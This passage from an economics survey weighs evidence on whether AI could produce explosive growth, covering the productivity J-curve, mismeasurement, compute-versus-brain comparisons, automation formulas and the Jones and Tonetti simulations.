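| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 90 | −10% |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 92 | +2.2% |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 99 | +7.6% |
| 4 | 0 | 25 | 105 | +6.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 105 | 0% |

In year 1 the firm appears 10% less productive because the same people and machines produce fewer sales, but they also produce $10 million of new working methods. By year 4 it appears 5% more productive than at the start, but the extra $5 million is an ordinary 20% return on the $25 million the firm put into redesign, like the return on a machine. If we count the redesign as both an output and an input, true TFP growth is zero in every year. On a graph, measured productivity falls and then rises above its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J.

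The equation that Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive for the error can be written as follows, where K is the unmeasured capital, r its yearly return, I the value of new unmeasured investment and Y measured output:

error in measured TFP growth = (r × change in K − change in I) / Y

In year 1, investment rises by 10 and the firm has no hidden capital from earlier years earning anything, so the error is −10/100, or −10%. In year 3, the finished redesign has grown by 10 and earns 2 more, while investment falls by 5, so the error is 7/92, or 7.6%. Once the firm stops adding to its hidden capital, the error in the growth rate disappears.

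In one real case, companies invested about $80 billion in driverless cars between 2014 and 2017 but sold very few rides. If all that money paid for work on the technology, it lowered measured US labour productivity growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The main evidence that firms own much hidden capital of this kind comes from the stock market. In a study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, each dollar of computer equipment and software in a firm was associated with about $10 of market value. They attribute most of the difference to the value of new methods and trained staff. But some of it could arise because well-run firms buy more computers and are also worth more for other reasons.

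Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure after counting the hidden investment that accompanies computer hardware and software. If the whole gap had opened in the thirty years after Solow's remark, it would have added about half a percentage point a year to TFP growth.

Mismeasurement does much less to explain why growth slowed after 2004. An earlier draft of *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) put the gap at 11.3% at the end of 2004, so it widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the next thirteen years. Labour productivity growth had dropped by 1.5 points, so this would account for at most a fifth of the drop. But if the first 11.3% built up from about 1970, growth before 2004 also needs to be corrected upwards by roughly 0.3 points a year,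 which leaves the slowdown about as large as before.

The estimate also implies that the United States was still on the early part of the curve in 2017, when firms were making new hidden investments faster than the old ones were paying off. That could mean a large payoff was still to come, or that computers need endless spending on training and support. David noted that owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price. He thought general-purpose machines, with their constant upgrades, had made some routine office work harder to do efficiently. If much of the spending on training and support only keeps the systems running, it is an operating cost and will never produce the upward part of the J.

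### Gains that the statistics miss

To find real output, statisticians divide spending by a price index. If the index overstates inflation by 1 percentage point, real growth comes out about 1 point too low. This can happen when a better product sells at a higher price and statisticians count the difference as inflation. It can also happen with new products, because statisticians often add a product to the index only after it has won a sizeable share of its market, when its steepest price falls are over. Free digital services such as social networks are even harder to measure, because people spend hours on them but pay nothing.

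Nobody disputes that official statistics miss a good deal, but mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if they began to miss more. David tested this explanation on the slowdown that began around 1970. A commission under the economist Michael Boskin had concluded that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 points a year. David made the extremely generous assumption that an error of 0.6 to 1.1 points affected output figures after 1966 and that there had been no error before. This raised estimated TFP growth for 1966–89 from almost zero to between 0.64% and 1.14% a year, still short of the 1.4% of the previous four decades.

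He also considered the shift towards industries whose output is hard to measure, such as construction, trade and finance. These grew from about 50% of private output in 1947–69 to 60% in 1969–90, but this explained no more than about 12% of the slowdown. David was more open to the idea that new products had become a bigger measurement problem. He roughly calculated that they rose from 9% to 46% of the goods on a typical American supermarket's shelves between 1975 and 1992. Computers may have contributed to this by making it cheaper to design and track many varieties, in which case they made their own benefits harder to measure. It is unclear, though, how much anyone gains from a few hundred more kinds of breakfast cereal and running shoe.

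If US labour productivity had kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004 instead of 1.3%, it would have been about 19% higher by 2016. With the same hours of work, that is roughly $3.5 trillion of extra output a year, or more than $10,000 for each American. For mismeasurement to explain the slowdown, free maps, searches and videos would have to be worth that much on top of any output that was already unmeasured in 2004.

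David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf tested the mismeasurement explanation in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (2016), and Chad Syverson tested it in 2017. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who include Syverson, report that these and two other studies, using different methods and data, all found that mismeasurement was not the main cause of the productivity slowdown. They add that earlier generations also enjoyed benefits that GDP did not include.

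Errors in computer prices do not explain the slowdown either. Computer manufacturing shrank as a share of US output after 2000, so an error of a given size in computer prices would understate US output by much less today than it did during the boom. Correcting the error in both periods would raise measured growth more in the boom years, making the slowdown larger.

The slowdown also reached nearly every rich country, which quirks of American price statistics cannot explain.

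### Real GDP is not a quantity of stuff

Philip Trammell, who co-wrote the review of growth models discussed earlier, raises a problem that would remain even if statisticians made no errors. In an interview with the research group Epoch AI, he argued that real GDP is not really a quantity. As in the Baumol effect, each good's growth is weighted by its current share of spending. Doubling the number of phones raises real GDP by about 1% if phones make up 1% of spending, and by about 10% if they make up 10%.

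Total measured growth therefore depends on the order of events. Trammell imagines two versions of the United States that are identical in 1950 and again in 2025, but in which inventions arrived in a different order and different people were rich in between. Measured growth over the 75 years could differ between them, even with perfect statistics. In principle, it could be any number, unless everyone had the same unchanging tastes and spent the same fraction of their income on each good however rich they became.

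He also imagines an economy whose only product is horses. If the number of horses doubles, real GDP doubles, so with enough horses GDP can reach any level. Yet most people would rather have what a middle-class American has today than any number of horses. The index can't properly measure the value of getting new kinds of things instead of more of the old ones.

New goods usually start out expensive and rare, and account for a tiny share of spending. That share rises as they get cheaper and people buy many more of them, then falls once people have nearly as much as they want. If AI kept inventing goods and quickly made each one abundant, most spending could always be on goods in the middle of this cycle, whose output was growing only moderately. The Baumol effect could then hold down measured growth even after full automation had removed every human bottleneck.

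Trammell presents this as a possibility to keep in mind and would find it odd if it kept growth near today's rate for good. He still thinks growth will more likely than not rise tenfold within five decades. His argument does suggest that the world could be transformed without explosive growth in measured output. It does less to explain the productivity record of computers, because electric light and antibiotics were new goods too, and the 2% trend that sceptics compare computers with comes from the same kind of index.

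### What would count against delay

Mismeasurement explains little of the slowdown, so this explanation depends mostly on delay. But delay can be used to excuse any result. The delay was 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity, so optimists can nearly always say that missing gains need another decade to appear.

The parallel with electricity offers one test of the claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared US labour productivity since 1970 with its path from 1890 to 1940, when electric motors and petrol engines were spreading. Both periods began with about 25 years of slow growth, followed by a decade of fast growth (1915–24 and 1995–2004) and then a slowdown. The earlier slowdown ended after eight years, and growth averaged 2.7% a year from 1933 to 1940. On the same timetable, computers should have produced a second wave of fast growth starting around 2013. They did not, and Syverson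 (2022), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, still described a slowdown of more than fifteen years. Some economists think that AI has since started the second wave, and the section on recent productivity figures discusses that claim.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues never gave a date, so the missed timetable weakens the analogy more than the general idea. But if AI counts as a new technology with its own J-curve, the expected delay starts over, and slow growth up to now is not evidence for or against it.

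We can also test the delay explanation without waiting for the national figures. If it is right, firms that buy the technology early and reorganise around it should pull ahead within several years and stay ahead until the others catch up. The seven-year pattern in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data fits this. The manufacturing industries that Acemoglu and colleagues studied do not fit it well, because outside computer-making the heavy investors soon lost their small advantage. Rivals catching up could explain the lost advantage, but then productivity should have surged across manufacturing as it did in the 1920s. The J-curve predicts more specifically that measured TFP should jump when firms cut back on hidden investment. If spending on training and reorganisation falls for several years and TFP stays flat, the hidden capital was probably worth much less than the stock market suggested.

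### A boom or an explosion

If delay is the right explanation, computers follow the pattern of earlier general-purpose technologies, in which a boom came after the delay. During the surge of the 1920s, TFP in the whole US private economy grew by 22%, or about 2% a year. Information technology contributed 1.5 points a year at its peak, and steam less than 0.4. *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan 2026) reports Carl Benedikt Frey's complaint that the J-curve leaves out how such booms end. The computer boom lasted barely a decade and hardly spread beyond the United States, which Frey blames on weak competition, regulation and poor incentives in research.

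Brynjolfsson and colleagues justify optimism about AI with examples of the same modest size. If driverless vehicles let 1.5 million Americans do the work of 3.5 million drivers, labour productivity would rise by 1.7%, or 0.17 points a year over ten years. Automating 60% of call-centre work would add another 0.1 points a year. They expect larger gains from the inventions that AI makes possible, but a dozen changes as big as driverless vehicles in the same decade would add only about 2 points a year.

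So delay answers one part of the sceptics' case, because weak productivity figures are normal in the early decades of a technology and do not show that it will never matter. But delay also weakens the case for explosive growth. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues cited slow adoption as their main reason for expecting so little from even very capable AI. If firms need twenty or thirty years to reorganise around each new technology, the gains from AI will be spread over the same period, and a tenfold gain in output over thirty years is only 8% a year. Anyone who blames delay for computers' weak productivity record and still expects growth of 30% a year has to explain why AI will spread so much faster.

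## How those who expect explosive growth explain slow growth and the computer record

Most proponents argue that slow growth is normal as long as people do most of the work, and delay plays only a small part in their case. They say growth stopped accelerating when extra output no longer led to extra people, and computers could not replace the missing people because they did too few kinds of work.

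### More people, more ideas

Davidson thinks a feedback loop drove the long acceleration of growth. Better ploughs and crops raised output, more food let more children survive, and a larger population had more ideas. Everyone could use the new ideas at once, so each round of the loop raised output by a larger percentage than the one before.

From about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output now produced richer and better educated people instead of more people. This broke the feedback loop between output and population, and growth in the leading economies soon stopped accelerating.

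Erdil and Besiroglu's model shows why losing one link mattered so much. In the model, growth accelerates if two numbers add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which output rises when all accumulable inputs rise by 1%. The second is the percentage by which TFP eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, which they put at 0.32. If people and machines are both accumulable, the first number is about 1, so the total is about 1.32 and growth accelerates. If only machines are accumulable, the first number falls to capital's share of income, about a third, and the total is only about 0.65. The second number would then have to be about twice their estimate for the total to reach 1.

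Davidson concluded from several growth models that the demographic transition would have stopped growth from accelerating even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. In the same models, growth would have kept accelerating through the twentieth century if rising output had kept increasing the population. These results count against the rival explanation that growth stopped accelerating because good ideas became scarce, though Davidson still thinks it reasonable to be unsure of the cause.

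Some evidence for the loop comes from regions that were isolated from one another for thousands of years and so could not share ideas. The economist Michael Kremer compared Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island. All five began with hunter-gatherers, and by 1500 their levels of technology ranked in exactly the order of their populations in 10,000 BCE. If the order were random, the chance of a perfect match would be 1 in 120. But the regions differed in other ways, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

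Most research on very long-run growth instead emphasises a single transformation around the Industrial Revolution. David Roodman's growth model, which relies on the loop and was fitted to ten thousand years of output, underpredicted how fast growth rose in that period. If growth was roughly constant until 1600 and then jumped once for other reasons, the loop explains little, and there is less reason to expect AI to restart the acceleration.

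### Ideas are getting harder to find

After the loop broke, growth continued at about 2% because the number of researchers kept rising. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found that the productivity of American research halves every 13 years, so the country must double its research effort that often just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

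Davidson uses their estimate in an equation for technological progress. Write A for the level of technology and X for research effort:

growth rate of A = constant × X × A^(−3.1)

When technology improves by 25%, the last term falls by half, so the same researchers produce half as much growth. Doubling research effort every 13 years raises it by about 5.5% a year. Dividing that by 3.1 gives technological progress of a little over 1.7% a year, close to what the leading economies have achieved.

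In this theory, steady growth is the result of a rapidly growing research effort, and it cannot last because population growth is slowing and the share of people who do research cannot rise forever. Davidson gives about 75% probability to theories of this kind, which trace recent growth to the growing population. Combined with the United Nations' population projections, they predict that growth in income per person will slow this century unless machines take over human work. Davidson is therefore not surprised by flat or falling growth today.

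If AI could do research, research effort could grow as fast as the economy could build chips. The returns to research also vary greatly between fields. Davidson cites estimates that put the exponent at −0.2 for computer hardware and −0.15 for machine-learning software, compared with −3.1 for the whole economy. With an exponent of −0.2, doubling research effort eventually makes hardware 32 times better, while the same doubling across the whole economy improves technology by 25%. A chip that is 32 times faster is not worth 32 times as much to its users, so this helps the case for explosive growth less than it seems to. But the supply of digital workers could still grow quickly even while most other ideas get harder to find.

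Computers can also be accumulated, and businesses and laboratories have bought them in huge quantities since the 1970s. Anyone who blames slow growth on a shortage of people therefore has to explain why computers did not make up for the shortage.

### Why doubling computers is not like doubling people

Carl Shulman argued in his interview with 80,000 Hours that when a country's population doubles and its stock of buildings and machines catches up, its output roughly doubles or more. Japan has few natural resources per person, but a large population and advanced technology have made it very rich. Extra people can do every kind of work, so no single kind expands far more than the others.

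Computers greatly increased the supply of one kind of mental work, arithmetic. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and early machines soon did that job far better, because human brains are badly suited to long multiplication. We now do billions of times as much arithmetic, but it is not worth billions of times what those people earned. Additional arithmetic became less and less valuable while the other inputs needed to make use of it stayed scarce.

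Shulman estimates that each doubling of computation has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase in computation, would raise revenue only fourfold. Oliner and Sichel's figures for American business are fairly close to this estimate. From 1970 to 1993, the computing power of the computers in use doubled about nine times, while their value in current dollars doubled about four times. Prices in general roughly tripled, so their value after inflation doubled about two and a half times, or a little over a quarter of a doubling for each doubling of computing power.

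He expects the fraction to rise from one-fifth to one or more as computers learn to do a larger share of all tasks. Recent chip sales are consistent with a rise. According to Epoch AI, the revenue that Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, earned from computing products grew from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later, which is 3.2 doublings. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of all AI chips sold grew roughly sixfold in 2023, and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that it has since grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Computing power therefore doubled about 3.9 times over the two years, and Nvidia's revenue rose by about 0.8 of a doubling for each of those doublings.

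Over the next nine months, Nvidia's revenue ran at about $148 billion a year, 45% more than before, while Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing power installed in 2025 was 2.7 times that of 2024. The fraction therefore fell to a little under 0.4, though including the missing quarter would probably raise it. Both fractions compare one company's revenue with the whole world's chips. They also measure what buyers paid for chips rather than what the chips produced, so an investment boom based on false hopes would give the same result.

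### All the world's chips compared with human brains

Shulman's other explanation is that computers supplied very little computation until recently. He likens one H100, an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022, to one human brain. On that basis, adding 10 million H100s to the world's 8 billion people would increase the total to 8.01 billion brains. Earlier computers were more like the brains of ants or flukeworms, and he sees no reason why doubling their number should have doubled the economy.

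The number of chips has grown a great deal since he made the comparison. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s at the start of 2026. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the largest data centres had the equivalent of about 12 million H100s in July, about 27% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 44 million. Epoch AI warns that these conversions are approximate because they compare chips by their top speed at one kind of arithmetic and ignore differences in memory.

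To convert this into brains, we can use Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the H100, which does about 4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed and perhaps 40% of that in practice. Forty-four million of them would do about 7 × 10²² operations a second. Estimates for the brain vary enormously. Erdil and Besiroglu use 10¹⁵ operations a second, while Restrepo (2025), in *We Wont be Missed*, gives a range of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. He also reports that all the world's computers together could do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980 and 10¹⁸ in 2007. The table shows how many brains these totals would equal:

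| Operations a second in one brain | All computers, 1980 | All computers, 2007 | AI chips, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1,000 | 70 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 0.1 | 100 | 7 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.001 | 1 | 70,000 |

Even 70 million is less than 1% of the human population, so Shulman's conclusion still holds, and very strongly for the decades that produced the Solow paradox. But raw computing capacity is a poor guide to the economic value of machines that can do only some tasks. Around 2000, computers earned more than 4% of US private business income, though all of them together had the capacity of no more than 1,000 brains. Comparing their capacity with that of brains explains why they could not have done most human mental work, but not how much they added at the work they could do, which depends on how scarce everything else was.

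The explanation is also becoming less useful. Chips can work all week, so 70 million brains' worth of them could work as many hours as about 300 million people in full-time jobs, nearly twice the American labour force. AI does far less work than that so far. Either the brain does far more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, or today's software gets much less out of each operation than the brain does, or chips spend much of their time on other things, such as training new models. Shulman stresses software, and says that within a few years some AI systems came to need only a hundredth of the computation for similar performance. Counting operations may also understate recent progress. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew nearly twice as much as raw computing power.

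If the total keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will match 8 billion brains in about 2031 on the lowest estimate of the brain's computing power, 2034 on the middle estimate and 2039 on the highest. Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, so spending on chips would have to almost double every year to sustain this growth. That might be possible for a few more years but is unlikely for thirteen. A lack of computation is therefore a good explanation of the past, and it could remain one for a long time if the brain's computing power is near the high end of the range.

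### Why full automation would be different

Davidson agrees with the sceptics that there is no particular reason to expect explosive growth if AI merely continues automation at its past pace. He thinks bottlenecks limited the gains from past automation. Full automation would leave no human bottlenecks, so growth models predict that it would have a much larger effect than automating one more set of tasks.

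Restrepo describes the change more precisely. Before machines can do all bottleneck work, computers and people need each other, and extra computers soon run short of human help. Afterwards their contributions simply add up:

output = A × (computation + human work)

Here human work is measured by the computation needed to replace it, and A is the output from one unit of computation. Once computation is much larger than human work, the economy grows at the same rate as computation. From 1980 to 2007, Restrepo's totals for the world's computers grew by about 29% a year. Output would have grown about that fast in an economy that had already automated all its bottleneck work, but the real economy still depended on people, and its output grew at the usual rate.

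Restrepo's model has no explosion to infinity, even when AI also does the science. But he takes the growth of computation as given, so the model can't show whether an economy run by machines would build chips faster or slower than we do now.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the same distinction to answer Ramani and Wang's point that electricity, cars and computers never raised trend growth. They agree that this record makes explosive growth unlikely from almost any new technology. Fusion power, for example, would be valuable, but they don't expect it to multiply growth. They argue that AI that could replace workers would be an exception because it would allow labour to be accumulated, whereas earlier inventions only made people more productive.

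This is a good reason not to treat AI that can do everything as just another invention. But no historical case can confirm it, since no technology has ever replaced human labour in general. Erdil and Besiroglu rely instead on many growth models reaching the same conclusion. Those models all share the assumption that a digital worker adds to output as a human would, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

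Some tasks may also never be automated, perhaps because people want a human carer or priest. Davidson thinks growth could still be explosive for a time, until spending on carers made up most of the economy. He doubts that this spending would ever grow so large, because governments would then be spending almost nothing on weapons and other sources of power that machines could produce.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how large such a temporary surge could be. If people still had to do a quarter of all tasks, and σ between tasks were one-third, unlimited machine work on the rest would raise output eightfold, or 30% a year if spread over eight years. They consider these assumptions pessimistic and think people would insist on human work for only 5–10% of tasks. But retraining could matter as much as automating the last few tasks, because the eightfold gain requires everyone who loses a job to move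 to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. If nobody moved, output would only double, which would have to happen in under three years to count as explosive.

### Could explosive growth escape the statistics?

Erdil and Besiroglu think official statistics would be unlikely to miss an explosion in output. They do believe that statisticians are slow to count new products, and that this partly explains why information technology seemed to add so little. But later revisions of US GDP don't consistently raise or lower the first estimates, and one study found that counting free online content would have added only 0.03 percentage points a year to American growth from 1995 to 2014.

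The evidence from revisions is weak because the first and revised estimates could both leave out the same things. A better argument is that statisticians would have to miss 25 percentage points every year to make 30% growth look like 5%, whereas the Boskin commission found an error of about 1 point in US inflation. This argument doesn't answer Trammell's concern that even a perfectly measured index might rise slowly if AI mostly created new kinds of goods.

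Erdil and Besiroglu add that they care about productivity statistics only as a rough measure of how much AI can change the world. They would still call growth explosive in the sense that matters if energy use, chip production or military strength soared while GDP did not. That is reasonable, but it makes their view harder to test unless they say in advance which quantities should rise and by how much.

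### Hammond's objection to the models

The economist Samuel Hammond expects AI to speed up science and growth, perhaps dramatically, but struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), he argues that the forecasts follow trivially from fragile assumptions. If machines do all the work and technology stays the same, output depends only on the stock of machines, K:

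output = A × K^α

Growth is steady only if α is exactly 1. If α is even slightly smaller, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly larger, output reaches infinity in finite time. Economists call this a knife-edge condition, and nobody has a strong reason to think that α is exactly 1 in the real economy.

The objection is correct about the infinite future but matters much less over a few decades. Suppose α is 0.95 because land and other fixed resources earn 5% of income. Ignoring wear and tear, the growth rate of the stock of machines, K, is proportional to K^(−0.05), so it halves only after the stock has grown about a millionfold. At 30% a year, that would take more than fifty years. If α were 0.68, however, the growth rate would halve by the time the stock had grown ninefold.

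Improving technology makes the condition for accelerating growth easier to meet. With research as productive as Bloom and colleagues found, growth accelerates for any α above 0.68. Davidson points out that the objection applies to constant growth, which usually needs a knife-edge condition. For growth to be constant in Erdil and Besiroglu's model, the sum has to be exactly 1. Models that explain growth by the number of researchers avoid this, but only by assuming that the population grows at a constant rate forever.

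Hammond's stronger point is that the estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research may not last. He expects it to fall towards zero without a major technological breakthrough, just as each extra worker adds less when there are too many. His example is Qatar, where an almost unlimited supply of migrants keeps the value of each extra worker very low. But those migrants are available mainly for a limited range of jobs, so the example is closer to the history of computers than to a doubling of every kind of worker and machine. His doubt about research is harder to answer, because the estimate comes from about 80 years of American data and nobody has seen what happens when research effort grows a thousandfold.

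He also doubts that increasing returns in one business carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may get better at making pizza as it grows, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas about pizza may not help make them. In some newer growth models, new products and firms similarly absorb the benefits of scale, which keeps growth constant. Davidson examined one such model, by Pietro Peretto, and found it hard to believe because it implies that output would reach infinity if the government banned new firms. He still took it as a reason to think steady growth somewhat more likely.

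Hammond prefers a different account of slow growth, based on work by the economist Thomas Philippon, in which TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, so its growth rate gradually falls. The yearly amount has changed only once in the United States in 130 years, around 1930, after factories had adopted electricity. Hammond expects AI to raise it again. Since this account and Davidson's both predict slowing growth until a major new technology arrives, we cannot use the slow growth of recent decades to decide between them.

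### What would count against these explanations

The population explanation predicts that, without advanced AI, growth will slow once the number of researchers stops rising. If income per person in the leading countries kept growing at 2% for several more decades, even though the number of researchers had stopped rising and machines did little research, then growth would not depend on research effort in the way Davidson believes. The explanation would also be doubtful if AI multiplied the amount of good research many times over and TFP growth stayed the same.

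Shulman's argument would fail if each doubling of computation still added only about a fifth of a doubling to what computers earn, even once computers could do most kinds of work and had the capacity of billions of brains. So far, demand for AI does not seem to be running out. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Sevilla (2026) finds that demand for the text AI models produce is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Arithmetic, by contrast, was plentiful and cheap long before the rest of the economy could use more of it. But we would expect demand to grow rapidly early in the life of any popular technology.

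The claim about full automation is the hardest to refute, because its defenders could always blame slow growth on some task that machines had not yet learned. But Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations limit how much slow growth this can explain. With σ at one-half, they calculate that unlimited machine work on 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold if all workers moved to the remaining tasks. The weak-link formula gives a tenfold rise even if none did, which over twenty years means growth of about 12% a year. If cheap machines did 90% of today's tasks in abundance and output still grew by only 4% a year over that period, the remaining 10% could not explain the shortfall, and the model would be wrong.

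## Whether growth must rise gradually before it rises fast

Sceptics and proponents disagree about how well today's growth of 2–3% a year predicts growth twenty years from now. Sceptics think automation would raise growth gradually, so steady growth today is evidence against an explosion soon. Proponents think most of the gain would come from automating the last few tasks, so growth could look fairly ordinary until automation is nearly complete.

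### Why the last tasks add the most

Erdil and Besiroglu have a formula for the gain from partial automation, the one behind the eightfold surge in the previous section. The economy has a fixed stock of workers and equipment that it can assign to any task, and machines do unlimited work on the tasks it has automated. If people still have to do a share f of all tasks, then:

output after automation / output before = f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

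With ρ at −1, which is the same as σ at ½, the right-hand side is 1/f². Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by about 23%. Going from two-tenths of tasks left to one-tenth quadruples it. The table shows some of the steps on the way, if each tenth takes five years:

| Tasks left to people | Output at the end, starting from 1 | Growth per year | Growth per year if nobody changes tasks |
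|---|---|---|---|
| 100% to 90% | 1.23 | 4% | 2% |
| 60% to 50% | 4 | 8% | 4% |
| 40% to 30% | 11 | 12% | 6% |
| 30% to 20% | 25 | 18% | 8% |
| 20% to 10% | 100 | 32% | 15% |

The last column uses the weak-link formula, which gives only a tenfold rise by the end. Both formulas include the tenfold gain from removing nine-tenths of the bottlenecks. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula also assumes that everyone who did the automated tasks moves to the remaining tenth of tasks, so each remaining task has ten times as many workers and output rises tenfold again. Retraining takes time, so the last column is probably more accurate for a fast transition. Both columns assume unlimited machine work. If AI never did more than about ten times the present amount of any task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation.

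In this example, growth from automation starts at 4% a year, stays below 10% for the first thirty years and ends above 30%, although firms automate at the same pace throughout. Even the initial 4%, which comes on top of growth from other sources, would be obvious. Flat growth is therefore good evidence that firms are not yet automating two percentage points of today's tasks every year, but it does not limit how fast they could automate later.

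The result also depends on what we mean by a steady pace. Suppose firms instead automate a tenth of the *remaining* tasks every five years. The first step is the same, and after fifteen years people still do 73% of tasks instead of 70%, a difference nobody could measure. After forty-five years they do 39% instead of 10%, and growth is still about 4% a year.

ChatGPT's estimates for US private business, which Jones and Tonetti used in their historical work, fit the second pattern better. In each of three successive periods between 1950 and 2023, firms automated an average of 1.6% to 1.9% of the remaining human tasks a year. This supports the sceptics, but only as far as ChatGPT's history of automation can be trusted. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require firms to automate about 17% of the remaining tasks every year, ten times the historical pace.

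Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections to their view. If full automation made the world 10,000 times richer but took eighty years, growth would average about 12% a year. They think the process could plausibly take thirty to forty years at most, and over thirty-five years the same gain would require average growth of 30% a year. They base this limit on how much more computation AI needs to learn harder tasks. The largest serious estimate they know of is that AI able to do everything would take ten billion times as much computation to train as AI that noticeably affects the economy. Better chips, better software and more spending would together close even that gap fairly quickly. But this argument covers only how long AI takes to become capable, and firms might take much longer to use it.

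Bottlenecks make early growth a worse guide to later growth. Erdil and Besiroglu compared economies in which full automation always raises output a hundredfold but σ differs. The lower σ was, the more of the gain came at the very end of automation. A sceptic who believes bottlenecks are severe should therefore expect little growth from automating most tasks, and should be less reassured when little growth appears.

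### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti built these forces into a simulation that starts in 2020. The economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. The resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks. That raises output, which pays for more research, a loop Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel. They assume people get better at their tasks by 0.5% a year, a number they chose by introspection.

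In the March 2026 version, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has in US private business. Income in 2060 is only 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%. US growth averaged 2.5% between 1950 and 1973, so economists in 2075 would have trouble telling the acceleration from an ordinary period of fast growth.

Jones and Tonetti ran this simulation with three endings. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, people must always do 3% of tasks, and growth eventually sinks to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. In the third, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero without reaching it. For about 75 years the three paths are indistinguishable. So in this model, which leading sceptics built, we can infer almost nothing from slow growth about whether growth will eventually explode,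 though we can infer a good deal about the next few decades if automation keeps to its historical pace.

The eventual outcome depends on the strength of the flywheel, Φ. If Φ is below 1, each turn adds less than the one before and growth settles at a steady rate. If it is above 1, growth explodes in the third case as well. Jones and Tonetti give a rough formula:

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of total output

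The automation rate, again as a share of the remaining human tasks, is 1.7% based on past patterns, so Φ is about (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or roughly 1. The exact value is 0.95, which implies that growth would very slowly climb to 19% a year. If Φ were 0.9, growth would climb to only 9%. If σ were 0.5 instead of 0.3, the rough formula would give a Φ of 1.3, and growth would explode. Nobody knows σ or the automation rate well enough to predict which of these outcomes would occur.

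Their fast case assumes that all machines improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, which makes Φ about 2. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In his May 2026 talk, Charles Jones called this case "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and showed newer figures in which growth reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040. The slow case's growth rates were each only about a tenth of a percentage point higher than in March.

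In the fast case, growth in 2020 is already 4.2% a year in the March version and 4.7% in the newer one, but actual US growth has stayed near 2%. The fast case therefore describes a country in which the break happened several years ago. In this model, a switch to computer-like automation roughly doubles growth at once, and the explosion follows almost forty years later. If the switch happened in 2026, growth would soon exceed 4%, and income would become infinite in the mid-2060s. There would be decades of warning, which is close to the sceptics' first premise.

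### What the critics would change

In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, output was 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without any acceleration. Coey wrote in March 2026 that the model is a reasonable way to measure past automation but is unlikely to change the minds of AI optimists, because nothing in it is specific to AI and a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago.

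Coey points to three omissions in the model besides aimed research and digital workers, which the section on bottlenecks covered. The model has a single stock of ideas, so AI cannot improve AI faster than it improves everything else. Its research parameters come from more than forty years of data, so they don't account for the possibility that AI may help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose better experiments. The model also assigns each task either to a machine or to a person, which leaves out AI that helps people do their work. If a nurse with an AI assistant could look after twice as many patients, the bottleneck in nursing would ease even if nursing were not automated.

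The last point is weaker than the others, because computers have helped people with their work for decades and growth has not risen. The first matters most for timing, since AI that speeds up its own development could shorten the simulated timeline by decades. The model by Davidson and colleagues, mentioned in the section on bottlenecks, addresses part of this by linking innovations in a network, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them.

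Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, accepts Jones's model but disagrees with its inputs. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest case, and believes the model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions. The data Jones and Tonetti used end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. McCluskey points instead to measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, which show AI completing longer and longer tasks. He thinks this trend will extend to physical work.

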